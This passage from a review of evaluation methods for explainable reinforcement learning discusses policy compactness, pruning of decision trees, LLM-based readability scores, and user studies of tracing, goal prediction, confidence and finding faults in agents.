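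Their other check used verification time. They generated 500 random queries for each environment, such as "is there any state near the ground in which this policy would push the lander down?", and timed how long software took to prove that the answer was no. They tested only neural networks, to avoid mixing different software. Verification time rose exponentially as the networks became slower and larger. Speed, size and verification time all measure a computer's workload, so it isn't surprising that they agree.

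Inference time also probably understates how much easier trees are to work through by hand. A processor multiplies two decimals about as quickly as it compares them, but a person needs much longer to multiply −30.830 by a velocity than to see whether the velocity is above a threshold. A byte count can mislead too, because shortening every variable name to one letter makes the file smaller but the policy harder to read.

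### Pruning the lander's tree

If a tree is too large, we can try cutting branches. Ringer and Tokic tested three ways of pruning the trees they had trained. The simplest limits the tree's depth. Another stops splitting a node once nearly all its training examples have the same action. Their own method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning, runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node and tries to remove the least visited ones.

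Rarely visited nodes can be vital, such as a branch that handles the last metre of a landing. The method therefore runs the pruned tree again after each cut and rejects the cut if the return drops too much in that step or falls below a fixed minimum. If it rejects a batch of cuts, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. After every step, it merges neighbouring leaves that choose the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

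Ringer and Tokic found that their method did better than the other two in most environments. In most tasks, the return fell slowly at first and then sharply after a certain point. It sometimes rose for a while, as in Acrobot, and they suggest that pruning had removed branches that fitted quirks of the training examples. The results for the version of the lander with continuous thrust were especially uneven:

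| Leaves | Average return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | ± 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 | ± 157.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 | ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | ± 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves passed the 200-point threshold, but the tree with 126 leaves did not. The trees with 31 and 33 leaves also fell short, and scores varied enormously from one landing to the next. Some of the differences between trees may therefore be luck, and an engineer who picks the tree with the best score from a long series is more likely to pick a lucky one. Testing the chosen tree on new landings would show whether it scores as well again.

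The pruning method also checks only the return, so a pruned tree may describe the network less faithfully than the tree before pruning.

Ringer and Tokic doubt that the number of leaves is a sufficient measure of interpretability. They note that a larger tree may be more readable than a smaller one if its tests use attributes people understand. For the lander, three tests on height and falling speed could be easier to follow than one test on a weighted combination of angle and sideways velocity. They recommend user studies to find out which measures reflect how well people understand a policy.

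### Scores for logical rules

Logical rules don't use weighted sums. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extract such rules from recordings of an agent. Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that searches for rules that account for a set of examples. Here each example consists of a state, the action the agent took and the actions it did not take. The researchers supply the vocabulary, such as "there is a shelf to the north", and the software searches for the shortest rules that fit the examples.

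The search already favours short rules, so Veronese and colleagues don't use length as a score. They propose four other scores, shown here with invented numbers for the lander.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | Of the times the agent took an action, the share in which the rules imply that action | The agent fired the main engine 200 times and the rules imply it in 150 of those states: 75% |
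| Feature coverage | Share of all the conditions in the rules that mention a given feature | 3 of 10 conditions mention falling speed: 30% |
| Syntactic distance | For one action, 1 − (rules that both sets contain / rules that either set contains) | Two sets have two rules each for the main engine and share one: 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
| Semantic distance | For one state, 1 − (actions that both sets imply / actions that either set implies) | One set implies "main engine", the other "main engine" and "left engine": 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 |

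The distances compare two sets of rules, for example from two agents or two stages of training. Both distances are needed because changing a threshold from 3 to 3.1 metres per second makes a rule count as completely different syntactically, even though the two versions choose the same action in almost every state.

Activation rate is really a measure of fidelity. It measures whether the rules imply the action the agent took, but not whether they also imply other actions, so rules that recommended all four of the lander's actions in every state would score 100%. The learning step discourages such rules because its examples include the actions the agent didn't take, but comparing rules from different sources would require a second score for false recommendations. Feature coverage also has a weakness, because a condition in a rule that never applies counts as much as one in a rule that applies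 constantly.

Veronese and colleagues tested the measures in a simulated warehouse where two robots fetch and deliver shelves. Activation rates rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. They interpret the rise as a sign that the rules and the agents' behaviour increasingly agree. That is reasonable, but even at the end the rules failed to imply the robots' actions about 70% of the time. The rules did much better for loading a shelf than for moving around, probably because a robot can reach the same place by many routes. When the team applied the rules to larger warehouses, the rates fell for most actions but stayed fairly high for loading.

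The other main test was a game in which two agents guard a landmark from a third. The two guards' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the intruder's. Veronese and colleagues think the guards had divided the work, each covering a different landmark. The return is a single total, so it could not have shown this.

The paper describes the warehouse rules as "human-readable and, apparently, meaningful", but no users tested them. One rule tells a robot that is carrying nothing to move forward if a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north, which makes obvious sense. Another tells a robot carrying such a shelf to move forward if it can see the other robot anywhere to the east. This rule is just as short and easy to apply, but it's hard to say why anyone would follow it.

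### A language model as the reader

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, tried to measure readability by giving a program to a reader that isn't human. Their LINT score works as follows:

1. A language model receives a program and explains it in ordinary words, without going through it line by line.
2. Another instance of the model checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first writes a new one.
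3. A third instance, which never sees the program, tries to rebuild it from the explanation. It makes five attempts.
4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the best attempt, from 0 to 1.

Without the ban on jargon, a model could output the code, or even all the weights of a neural network, as its explanation, and the rebuilt program would be perfect.

Bashir and colleagues, using GPT-4, first tested LINT on ten standard programming tasks in C, such as sorting a list. Each task had a normal program and a winning entry from a contest for unreadable code. The normal programs all scored 1 and the contest entries all scored 0. In the example they print, the normal program has thirteen lines and the contest entry has four, so a count of lines or bytes would have ranked the contest entry as easier to understand, whereas LINT ranked the two correctly.

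They then scored policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. To make the policies harder to read, they added lines that didn't change what the policies did. The table gives the share of game states in which the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original.

| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a computer search | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
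| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The scores fall as the clutter increases, as Bashir and colleagues had predicted. A policy picked at random from the same computer-written collection matched the original in 0.733 of states, so for the most cluttered programs in the first row, the explanation was no better than substituting a random one. A score of 0.73 here means that the explanation conveyed almost nothing specific about the original policy.

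This part of the experiment is weaker evidence for LINT than the C programs, because the cluttered versions are also longer and a simple line count would have ranked them the same way. The experiment also didn't have people read the programs. Bashir and colleagues assume that obfuscated code is harder for people to understand, which is reasonable for extreme cases but doesn't show that LINT can rank two ordinary policies. They still regard user studies as the gold standard.

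Bashir and colleagues also warn that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner, or less knowledge of an unusual programming language than its users. The score also depends on the model, since a stronger one than GPT-4 might disregard the useless lines and give the cluttered programs high scores, although people would find them no easier to understand. If developers trained policies to maximise LINT, the model's explanations might come to contain disguised code, so Bashir and colleagues advise against using LINT as a target.

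### Fifteen people trace a policy

Studies with people are few and mostly small. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva and colleagues gave 15 participants three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states by hand, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was.

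Participants were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both more highly. The network had already been simplified by limiting its weights to two possible values, to make the arithmetic easier. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The results support the idea that tests are easier to follow than sums. But Silva and colleagues report only times and ratings, so we don't know how many actions people got right.

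Making the policies readable also lowered their returns. Silva and colleagues trained trees whose tests give graded answers, which makes the trees easier to improve in small steps, and then converted each test to a plain yes or no. The return barely changed for the pole-balancing tree, from 500 to 499.5, but fell from 97.9 to −88 for *Lunar Lander*. The study asked people to read a tree from the pole-balancing task, so its results don't show that a readable tree could also perform well on *Lunar Lander*.

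Two recent papers, one by Qian and colleagues and one by Qian and Zhao, use a similar tracing task. Participants see a state from an Atari game and a surrogate policy, and are asked to infer the agent's action. In the first study, the surrogate's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. A participant can check whether the seventh number is above a threshold without knowing what it represents. Success at this task would show that people can carry out the policy's steps, but not that they know what in the game the agent is responding to.

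### Which kinds of length slow readers down

To find out what makes rules hard to use, we need to change one thing at a time. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this in six experiments, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people online, of whom 367 passed the practice questions and met the other criteria. The rules described imaginary aliens' food preferences or medical treatment, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand rather than deriving them from a learned policy.

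In three tasks, participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and decided whether changing one fact would change the answer. The experiments varied the length of the rules, how often the same terms appeared, and the number of new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules.

New concepts slowed people down most. Each one added about 6 seconds to the time for a correct answer, and going from few to many added around 20 seconds. Each extra line added about 1 second, and greater length added around 10 seconds in total, although the effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating terms made little difference.

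Lage and colleagues also compared concepts that were given names and definitions with concepts written out in full wherever they occurred. People took roughly 8 to 13 seconds longer with the named concepts, although the researchers had expected names to help. One explanation they suggest is that the definitions made the rules harder to scan.

This is a problem for compactness measures, because naming a concept is an easy way to shorten a policy. Suppose a program for the lander checks in four places whether the craft is tilted by more than 0.2 or spinning faster than 0.5. Defining this condition once as "unstable" reduces the program's size in bytes, but the study suggests that a new reader may take longer to work out an action. The result might reverse with practice, because participants met a different alien in each question, whereas an engineer who uses the same policy for months would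 learn "unstable" once and keep benefiting from it.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed and had removed those who failed the practice questions, so added difficulty probably slowed people down instead of causing more mistakes. The type of question mattered more. People took up to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change to the input would alter the answer than to predict the answer, and they made significantly more mistakes. Researchers who report that people can "use" a ten-line policy therefore need to say what people used it for.

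### Checking a rule against everything that could happen

Tracing a policy gives the action for one state, but an engineer who has to approve the lander needs to know whether the rules allow a crash from any state it may reach. Some evidence suggests that people are poor at judging this.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested *formal specifications*, which are precise statements of what a system must do over time. A specification for a robot might require it to stay two cells away from its opponents at every step and to reach a flag by step 20. Researchers often call them interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on people other than the authors.

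In one study, 62 people, including 13 familiar with formal methods, judged specifications for a game of capture the flag. For each specification, they decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether some such plans could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They saw the specification as a logical formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50%. Participants were biased towards that answer, and they usually recognised valid specifications but usually missed the ones that allowed a loss. Missing those is the error that matters most in a safety check. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

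Neither the format nor the complexity of the specifications made a significant difference, although people preferred the English text. Complexity was measured by the number of symbols and by how deeply the conditions were nested. The result suggests that cutting a specification from 49 symbols to 17 isn't enough to make people good at checking it. Size may still matter, because the specifications were all fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues noticed a slight tendency towards more errors on the complex ones.

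The likely reason is that the task requires people to imagine every plan the rules permit. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they found one winning plan. They suggest showing example runs alongside the rules or asking people to pick the valid specification from several. They also recommend training people to look for ways rules can fail.

For the lander, software could do some of this work by searching for a state near the ground in which the policy does something dangerous. Kohler and colleagues' results for neural networks suggest that this search takes far less time when the policy is small. That could help an engineer even if the smaller policy were no easier to understand.

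## Do explanations let people predict an agent?

Someone who understands the lander should be able to predict, for example, which engine it will fire next or what it is trying to achieve. Researchers can test this by asking volunteers questions with known answers. Gyevnar and Towers collect four such prediction tasks for people who debug agents, and suggest also recording how long each answer takes. The table applies these tasks to the lander. A *sub-goal* is an aim for the next few actions.

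| Task | Question about the lander | Explanations it suits | Explanations that give the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which engine will it fire now? | Readable trees, displays of Q-values | Any that name the action |
| Sub-goal | Will it level out, slow down or move sideways first? | Forecasts of the next few seconds | Only those that label the sub-goal |
| Goal | Is it trying to land, save fuel or crash? | Accounts of long-term behaviour or expected reward | Any that state the goal |
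| Change of state | What change would make it fire another engine? | Readable trees | Counterfactuals |

Predicting an agent's next action, which Doshi-Velez and Kim called forward simulation, is the easiest prediction task to set up. Most earlier studies that scored what people did with an explanation used this task, including one by Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) on causal explanations. Researchers can also ask people to predict the next several actions, or the action the agent ranks lowest.

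However, the answer may be easy to guess. If the lander does nothing in 70% of the test states, a volunteer who always answers "nothing" scores 70%, compared with 25% for picking at random among the four actions. The task also reveals little about whether people understand long episodes, because an engineer could predict each of a thousand actions correctly without understanding their combined effect.

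To test goal prediction, researchers train several agents in the same environment, each on a different reward function, and ask volunteers which goal a given agent is pursuing. The researchers know the right answer because they wrote the reward functions. The options can include goals that no sensible person would set, such as dying as soon as possible, to test whether people notice an agent doing the wrong thing. An explanation can reveal the goal without stating it. For example, reward bars for the lander with one tall bar labelled "fuel" would nearly do so.

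Sub-goals would often be more useful to an engineer than either of these, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal. Researchers might have to label states by hand, and a volunteer's score would then partly measure agreement with the labeller.

In the change-of-state task, volunteers pick from a set of altered states or edit the state themselves. Checking whether an alteration changes the policy's action takes little computation, but checking that it is the smallest one that does takes much more. Trees have an advantage because people can trace the altered state through them by hand. Even so, Lage and colleagues found that people were slower and less accurate on this type of question than on plain prediction.

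Response time is easy to record but is a noisy proxy for mental effort. It means little without accuracy, since people can also answer quickly and be wrong.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation baseline for any of these tasks. In some studies, the baseline could be a plain description of the agent's next action, such as "it will now move left", because people often call something an explanation when others would call it a description. An explanation that does no better than that baseline adds little.

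### Four Ms. Pac-Man agents

Towers and colleagues put goal prediction into practice with 100 participants. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating an energy pill, the player can eat ghosts too for a while. The agents had different rewards:

- *Eat dots*: +1 for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts*: +1 for each pill and each ghost.
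- *Survive*: +0.5 for every time step alive.
- *Lose a life*: −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. They answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, in random order.

Towers and colleagues used 20 moments and generated explanations for all four agents at each one, so every picture appeared equally often with every goal. Someone who ignored the explanations and studied only the pictures could therefore expect to score 25%, the same as by guessing.

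| Explanation | What it showed | Accuracy | People with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training video | The agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward forecast | The reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, as text and a chart | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | The parts of the screen that most influenced the next move | 22.5% | 5 |

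If all 100 people had guessed, about five would have got at least three answers right. With the saliency maps, five did, and with the reward forecasts and described actions, only slightly more did. Even with the videos, only 11 people identified all four goals. The best participant got 9 of the 16 questions right, and the worst got one.

With 400 answers per method, guessing would usually give an accuracy between about 21% and 29%. Saliency maps and described actions fall inside this range. The described action is roughly the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers suggest, although Towers and colleagues treat it as an explanation method. Reward forecasts led to only 25 more correct answers out of 400 than described actions did, while videos led to 98 more.

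### What people did with each explanation

Accuracy varied widely between goals. With reward forecasts, participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% for the other three goals. Towers and colleagues point out that only this agent expected negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Someone who used only the sign would get this goal right every time and guess among three options otherwise, averaging 50% overall. Participants averaged 34.9%, which suggests that many missed information that was on the screen. Reward forecasts were the most technical of the explanations, since they required some idea of what a reward is.

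With described actions, accuracy was 46.5% for "survive" and about 23% on average for the other goals. But participants chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, compared with 59 for "eat energy pills and ghosts". Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to stay alive or eat dots. Part of the accuracy for "survive" therefore comes from how often participants guessed it.

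The same caution applies to the videos' best result, 69.3% for the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts, because participants also gave this answer for other agents. For the agent that ate dots, 46 answers named energy pills and ghosts and only 41 were correct. The two strategies overlap, because an agent that chases ghosts also eats dots along the way.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often mistook the agent whose goal was to die for one whose goal was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider relevant to a goal differ from those the network relies on. This fits Atrey and colleagues' earlier finding that people read strategies into bright patches. But accuracy was so close to guessing that some of these patterns may be due to chance.

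Response time was only weakly related to accuracy. For three of the four methods, correct and incorrect answers took about equally long. With described actions, correct answers took longer (p = 0.029), perhaps because people were imagining how the move could serve each goal, but one such result among four tests is weak evidence. People who spent longer on the whole survey did somewhat better, but the correlation of 0.325 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

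### How far the result reaches

The videos did best, but this may have little to do with explanation. Towers and colleagues deliberately chose goals that lead to visibly different behaviour, so watching an agent play should itself help people identify its goal. The method also searches the agent's training for a moment that resembles the current one. To find out whether this search helps, a study would have to compare these videos with ordinary clips of the same length showing the same agent.

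Goal prediction also suits the videos and forecasts, which cover future events, better than SARFA and the described action, which concern only the next move. The result is good evidence that SARFA's maps don't help the public identify an agent's goal. The maps might still help someone predict the next move or find a fault in the input, but the study didn't test either use.

Towers and colleagues present the task as a simulation of debugging, but they recruited English speakers in North America and the UK through a crowdsourcing site. The participants' age, education and prior knowledge of AI and the game together accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy. Probably few of them debug agents for a living, however, and an engineer who works with rewards every day would be more likely to notice a minus sign.

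Towers and colleagues name several limits of their study. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, so a low score may partly reflect the instructions. The survey included comprehension questions but no later checks that people were still paying attention. The agents sometimes made poor moves for their own goals, which would mislead even a careful observer. Four questions per method is too few, because one mistake changes a person's score by 25 points. They would now ask five or six, or drop one method and ask ten to twelve.

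### Other questions about strategy

Towers and colleagues compare their work with two 2023 studies that also used agents trained on different rewards, but with different questions. Septon, Huber and colleagues tested explanations of single decisions combined with summaries of whole policies. The researchers ranked reward functions from the best human behaviour to irrational behaviour, showed participants a random pair of agents, and asked which was better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and participants can choose correctly without knowing either agent's goal, for example because one keeps dying.

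Huber, Demmler and colleagues tested visual counterfactuals, which were altered game screens. They gave their agents different weightings of rewards such as dots, energy pills and ghosts, then asked participants to pick the two reward sources that mattered most to an agent. This tests counterfactuals well because participants still have to work out the agent's priorities themselves.

According to Towers and colleagues, participants in all three studies performed poorly and were highly confident, and their self-ratings had little or no connection to their accuracy. The agreement makes these findings somewhat more convincing because the studies used different explanations and questions. But all three used questions about an agent's overall strategy, so they don't show that people would do equally badly on questions about single actions.

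A larger study had more favourable results. *xSRL* describes a method for explaining agents that have to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The study divided 270 people among nine conditions, which combined three types of explanation with three ways of making the agent safer. The first type gave the expected reward and risk at particular moments. The second was a graph of the agent's behaviour, with arrows for its actions connecting groups of similar states. The third, xSRL itself, added the reward and risk estimates to the graph.

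Participants answered questions about two scenarios in which an attacker interfered with the agent's actions. In one of them, a safety mechanism could step in. Participants had to say which action the agent would probably take in a high-risk state, why it took that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation | Accuracy without the safety mechanism | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
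| Reward and risk at single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with reward and risk | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The team concludes that combining the graph with reward and risk works best. The graph seems to help, but there is little evidence that adding reward and risk improves it. The two graph versions tied without the safety mechanism, and with it they differed by about ten correct answers out of 270. A separate breakdown by safety mechanism also lists 40.2% for the plain graph, which doesn't fit the 73.7% average, whereas about 68% would.

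Every group received an explanation, and everyone had watched videos of the agent failing under attack and succeeding with the safety mechanism. Some people could have answered the question about success from the videos alone, so we can't tell how much any of the explanations added.

In a separate fidelity test, the graphs matched only 32% to 34% of the actions of the agents with safety mechanisms, so a participant who read such a graph perfectly could still be wrong about most of the agent's moves. Testing whether people can predict the agent therefore requires an answer key based on the agent's own actions. If the key followed the graph, a high score would show only that people can read graphs.

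### Reading the tree or predicting the network

Two studies of decision trees have this problem. Qian and Zhao gave their tracing task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues later gave theirs to 50 people for *ReShap*. In both, participants used a tree that imitates a neural network to work out the action in each of four Ms. Pac-Man states. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, even if the network would have chosen a different action.

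For example, one question in the later paper gives a state in which feature 12 is 6,892.5, feature 4 is 765.0 and feature 2 is 6,187.5. The tree printed in the earlier paper first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.7, and finally whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.6. All three conditions are true, so the answer is action 7. Both papers acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning.

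A high score would show that people can read the tree. Whether they can also predict the network depends on the tree's fidelity. Suppose people read the tree correctly 95% of the time and the tree agrees with the network in 80% of states. If the two kinds of error are independent, people will read the tree correctly and the tree will agree with the network in only 76% of cases, although the study would report 95% accuracy.

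The questions in the later study seem to belong to the earlier paper's tree, although Qian and colleagues state that they based them on the *ReShap* tree. The questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features in the earlier tree, and the values are on the same scale as its thresholds. The *ReShap* tree starts by testing feature 13 and continues with features 7 and 11 in the worked example. If participants saw the earlier tree, the study tested a different explanation from the one the paper proposes.

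Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves "human comprehension and trust". Even if participants saw the right tree, the study doesn't support this well, because it didn't compare the tree with another explanation or with no tree. Both papers describe one game and one tree as a narrow basis and propose broader studies. Even a small design change would help. One group could predict the network's actions with the tree and another without it, and the researchers could score both groups' predictions against what the network did.

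### Feeling sure and being right

Researchers who ask people to rate explanations often follow the recommendations of Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2019). Gyevnar and Towers complain that these researchers often lack a grounding in survey design, which can introduce bias.

Towers and colleagues collected both ratings and answers, so their data show how well the two match. In the table, we combined the two highest of their five confidence levels into one group and the two lowest into another. The last column gives the average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the explanation helped people understand the agent's goal.

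| Explanation | Confident answers (of 400) | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy when unconfident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training video | 271 | 57% | 38% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 180 | 37% | 35% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 220 | 28% | 33% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 188 | 24% | 18% | 3.23 |

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the videos. When actions were described in words, people were confident in more than half their answers but got just over a quarter of those right. They also rated their understanding almost as highly as with the videos, although their accuracy was 24 points lower. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent.

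A team that relied on the questionnaire would have correctly picked the videos as the most accurate, since they came first on every rating. But it would have ranked the reward forecasts last, although they came second in accuracy. The ratings for ease of identifying the goal and for overall confidence matched each other in order, and both also put the forecasts last.

Towers and colleagues found no correlation between most of these overall ratings and people's accuracy. This is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems, because a person's score for one method could only range from zero to four correct, and that much noise would hide a moderate correlation. For saliency maps and described actions, accuracy was also close to guessing, so people may have differed very little in real skill. Even with the best method, 43% of the answers people gave with confidence were wrong. This is more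 worrying than the missing correlation because it doesn't depend on comparing ratings and accuracy across people.

Asking people what they think of an explanation is still useful. Gyevnar and Towers, who argue for objective measures, want researchers to keep subjective questions because people's views affect whether they adopt a tool. An engineer won't use an accurate explanation that they find unbearable to read. Confidence ratings can also distinguish between two explanations that both lead to 30% accuracy. If one leaves people unsure and the other leaves them certain, the second is more dangerous. Gyevnar and Towers warn that people with strong false beliefs about an agent may be worse off than people who saw no explanation.

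Even so, Gyevnar and Towers point out that a high rating may show only that people like an explanation. The described actions are a clear example of this problem.

Ratings of trust have a similar weakness. In both tree studies, participants answered four questions and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high"). The papers describe this as trust calibration, but calibrated trust means trusting something more when it is more reliable, which a single rating of a single tree can't show. The questions gave participants practice in following the tree's tests, but the answers were scored against the tree, so participants couldn't find out how often it was wrong about the network.

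## Do explanations help people fix, supervise or work with an agent?

People usually want an explanation so they can act on it, such as by repairing the lander or deciding when to take over control. To test whether an explanation is useful, researchers therefore have to choose a user and a task, and compare results on that task with and without the explanation.

| User | Task | Outcome to measure | Fair comparison |
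|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find out why the lander crashes in a crosswind | Correct cause, time taken, return after the repair | The same recordings and tools without the explanation |
| Operator | Decide when to override the lander | Good manoeuvres left alone, bad ones stopped | The same controls without the explanation |
| Teammate | Share a job with an agent | Joint score, time taken, how often the partners get in each other's way | The same partner without the explanation |
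| Clinician | Choose a dose with advice from a treatment policy | Quality of the decision | The recommended dose alone |
| Learner | Land the craft by hand | Return on new landings without help | The same practice without the explanation |

The teammate's outcomes come from Gyevnar and Towers, who warn that a team can complete a task well without any explanation. A clinician who sees a recommended dose with the reasons for it may change a prescription because of the dose alone, so measuring what the reasons added requires a comparison group that sees only the dose.

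### Finding a planted fault

In most fault-finding studies, researchers build a fault into an agent so they know what participants should find. Olson and colleagues hid the player's ship from a Space Invaders agent and trained it until it scored about as well as a normal agent. Sixty people watched a video of each agent and said which one was faulty. They then studied 20 explanations, ten per agent, and answered again.

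Half of the participants saw counterfactual states, which are generated game screens that would make the agent act differently. The number of them who picked the faulty agent rose from 17 of 30 (57%) to 27 (90%). None of them had worked out from the videos what the agent couldn't see, but 60% did after seeing the explanations. The other half saw real screens, each chosen from 25 million recorded steps as the most similar one where the agent had acted differently. The number who picked the faulty agent in this group fell from 19 of 30 to 14, which could be due to chance. These real screens often differed from the original in irrelevant ways, such as having many more enemies.

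Both groups answered twice and had the same amount of practice, but only the first group improved. This is good evidence that the generated screens helped and that the gain didn't come from practice alone. Olson and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the before and after answers as if they came from different people. We repeated the analysis with a test for paired answers, and the p-value is about 0.02 or lower no matter which individuals changed their answers.

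Two design choices favoured the explanations. Olson and colleagues rejected faults that people could easily spot by watching, such as hiding half the screen, so the study covers only a fault that videos reveal almost nothing about. They also generated the faulty agent's screens with a stronger setting than they used for most agents, to make the changes easier to see. Part of the visible difference between the two agents may have come from that setting.

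In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested pictures of what an agent would have needed to see to choose a different action. A world model predicts how the world changes after an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second model to run in reverse. It takes an action the agent should have taken and the result of that action, and generates the earlier scene in which the agent would have chosen that action.

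The agent had to make coffee in a simulated kitchen from odd ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers changed something in the kitchen and the agent failed or struggled. Seventy people watched the videos and looked at four snapshots from each, and 37 of them also saw the generated scenes. Participants identified the cause by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

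| Change to the kitchen | Correct with generated scenes | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

These are large differences between randomly assigned groups, and people took about as long with the scenes as without them. But the comparison doesn't show why the scenes helped. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging kitchen, so a picture of what the agent expected was close to a picture of the original kitchen, and people could spot what had changed by comparing it with a snapshot. A photograph of the kitchen before the change might have worked equally well without any model of the agent. A third group given that photograph could have tested this.

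People who saw the scenes also reported more trust, although every video showed the agent in difficulty. The trust survey asked about "the tool", so they may have been rating the error report rather than the agent.

### Choosing which clips to watch

A person watching a video summary can only find faults that appear in the clips. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. One played well. Another detected cars from too far away and became overcautious. The third received such a heavy penalty for drowning that it never jumped onto the logs.

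The study compared 11 ways of choosing clips, such as the moments the agent valued most, the moments it valued least, and rare situations. The researchers analysed answers from 77 people, who each saw clips chosen in six of these ways. They judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was overall.

No type of clip gave people an accurate picture of all three agents. Clips of only the worst moments made the good agent look weak. People who saw a summary with one clip of every type made poor judgements and were the least confident, while those who saw a mixture of common and rare situations did fairly well. All participants saw selected clips, so the study can't show whether any selection is better than an ordinary recording of a game.

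The answer key also has a problem. For the question about practice, Sequeira and Gervasio counted how often each agent died in each part of the screen. The agent that feared water had no deaths in the river because it never jumped. In 2,000 test games it lost 3,604 lives to cars and 2,396 by running out of moves. A viewer who said it needed practice on the river would have disagreed with the key, even though Sequeira and Gervasio say jumping onto logs was its main difficulty. So the poor scores for this agent may not mean viewers misunderstood it.

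People could also choose the clips themselves. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (Amitai and colleagues, 2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool for searching recordings of an agent. The user describes the start and end of a clip with drop-down menus, and can add a condition on what happens in between. ASQ-IT turns these choices into a logical formula and shows up to four matching clips.

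Thirteen graduate students used either ASQ-IT or HIGHLIGHTS clips to investigate a simulated driver. The driver behaved normally until it was in the second lane with another car in the lane below, when it began trying to hit other cars. Four of the eight students who used ASQ-IT identified this exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. This is only weak evidence that ASQ-IT helps more, because if five of the thirteen would have succeeded with either tool, at least four of those five would land in the ASQ-IT group by chance about 32% of the time.

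The interviews are more informative than the scores. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers included the right trigger among their first ideas, but three of them then dropped it for a vaguer one. They couldn't ask for clips that would test an idea, and one said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help. Students with ASQ-IT could look for the same traffic in a different lane and see whether the driver still misbehaved. A researcher sat with every student, which may have affected how both groups worked.

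Rachum and colleagues note that no earlier fault-finding study compares explanation methods directly on a controlled set of faults. None of the four studies above asked anyone to repair the agent, and a developer who knows that the lander handles crosswinds badly may still not know how to change its training.

### A bug in a commercial game

*XRL-Bench* describes a case at NetEase that does include a repair. Importance scores helped engineers working on the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* trace a fighter's extra attack to an interface bug. An expert player makes only one ordinary attack before the special move, but the fighter made more. The engineers first used the scores to see which inputs generally led to the special move. The top five, which included the fighter's health and whether the opponent was on the ground, made sense to them.

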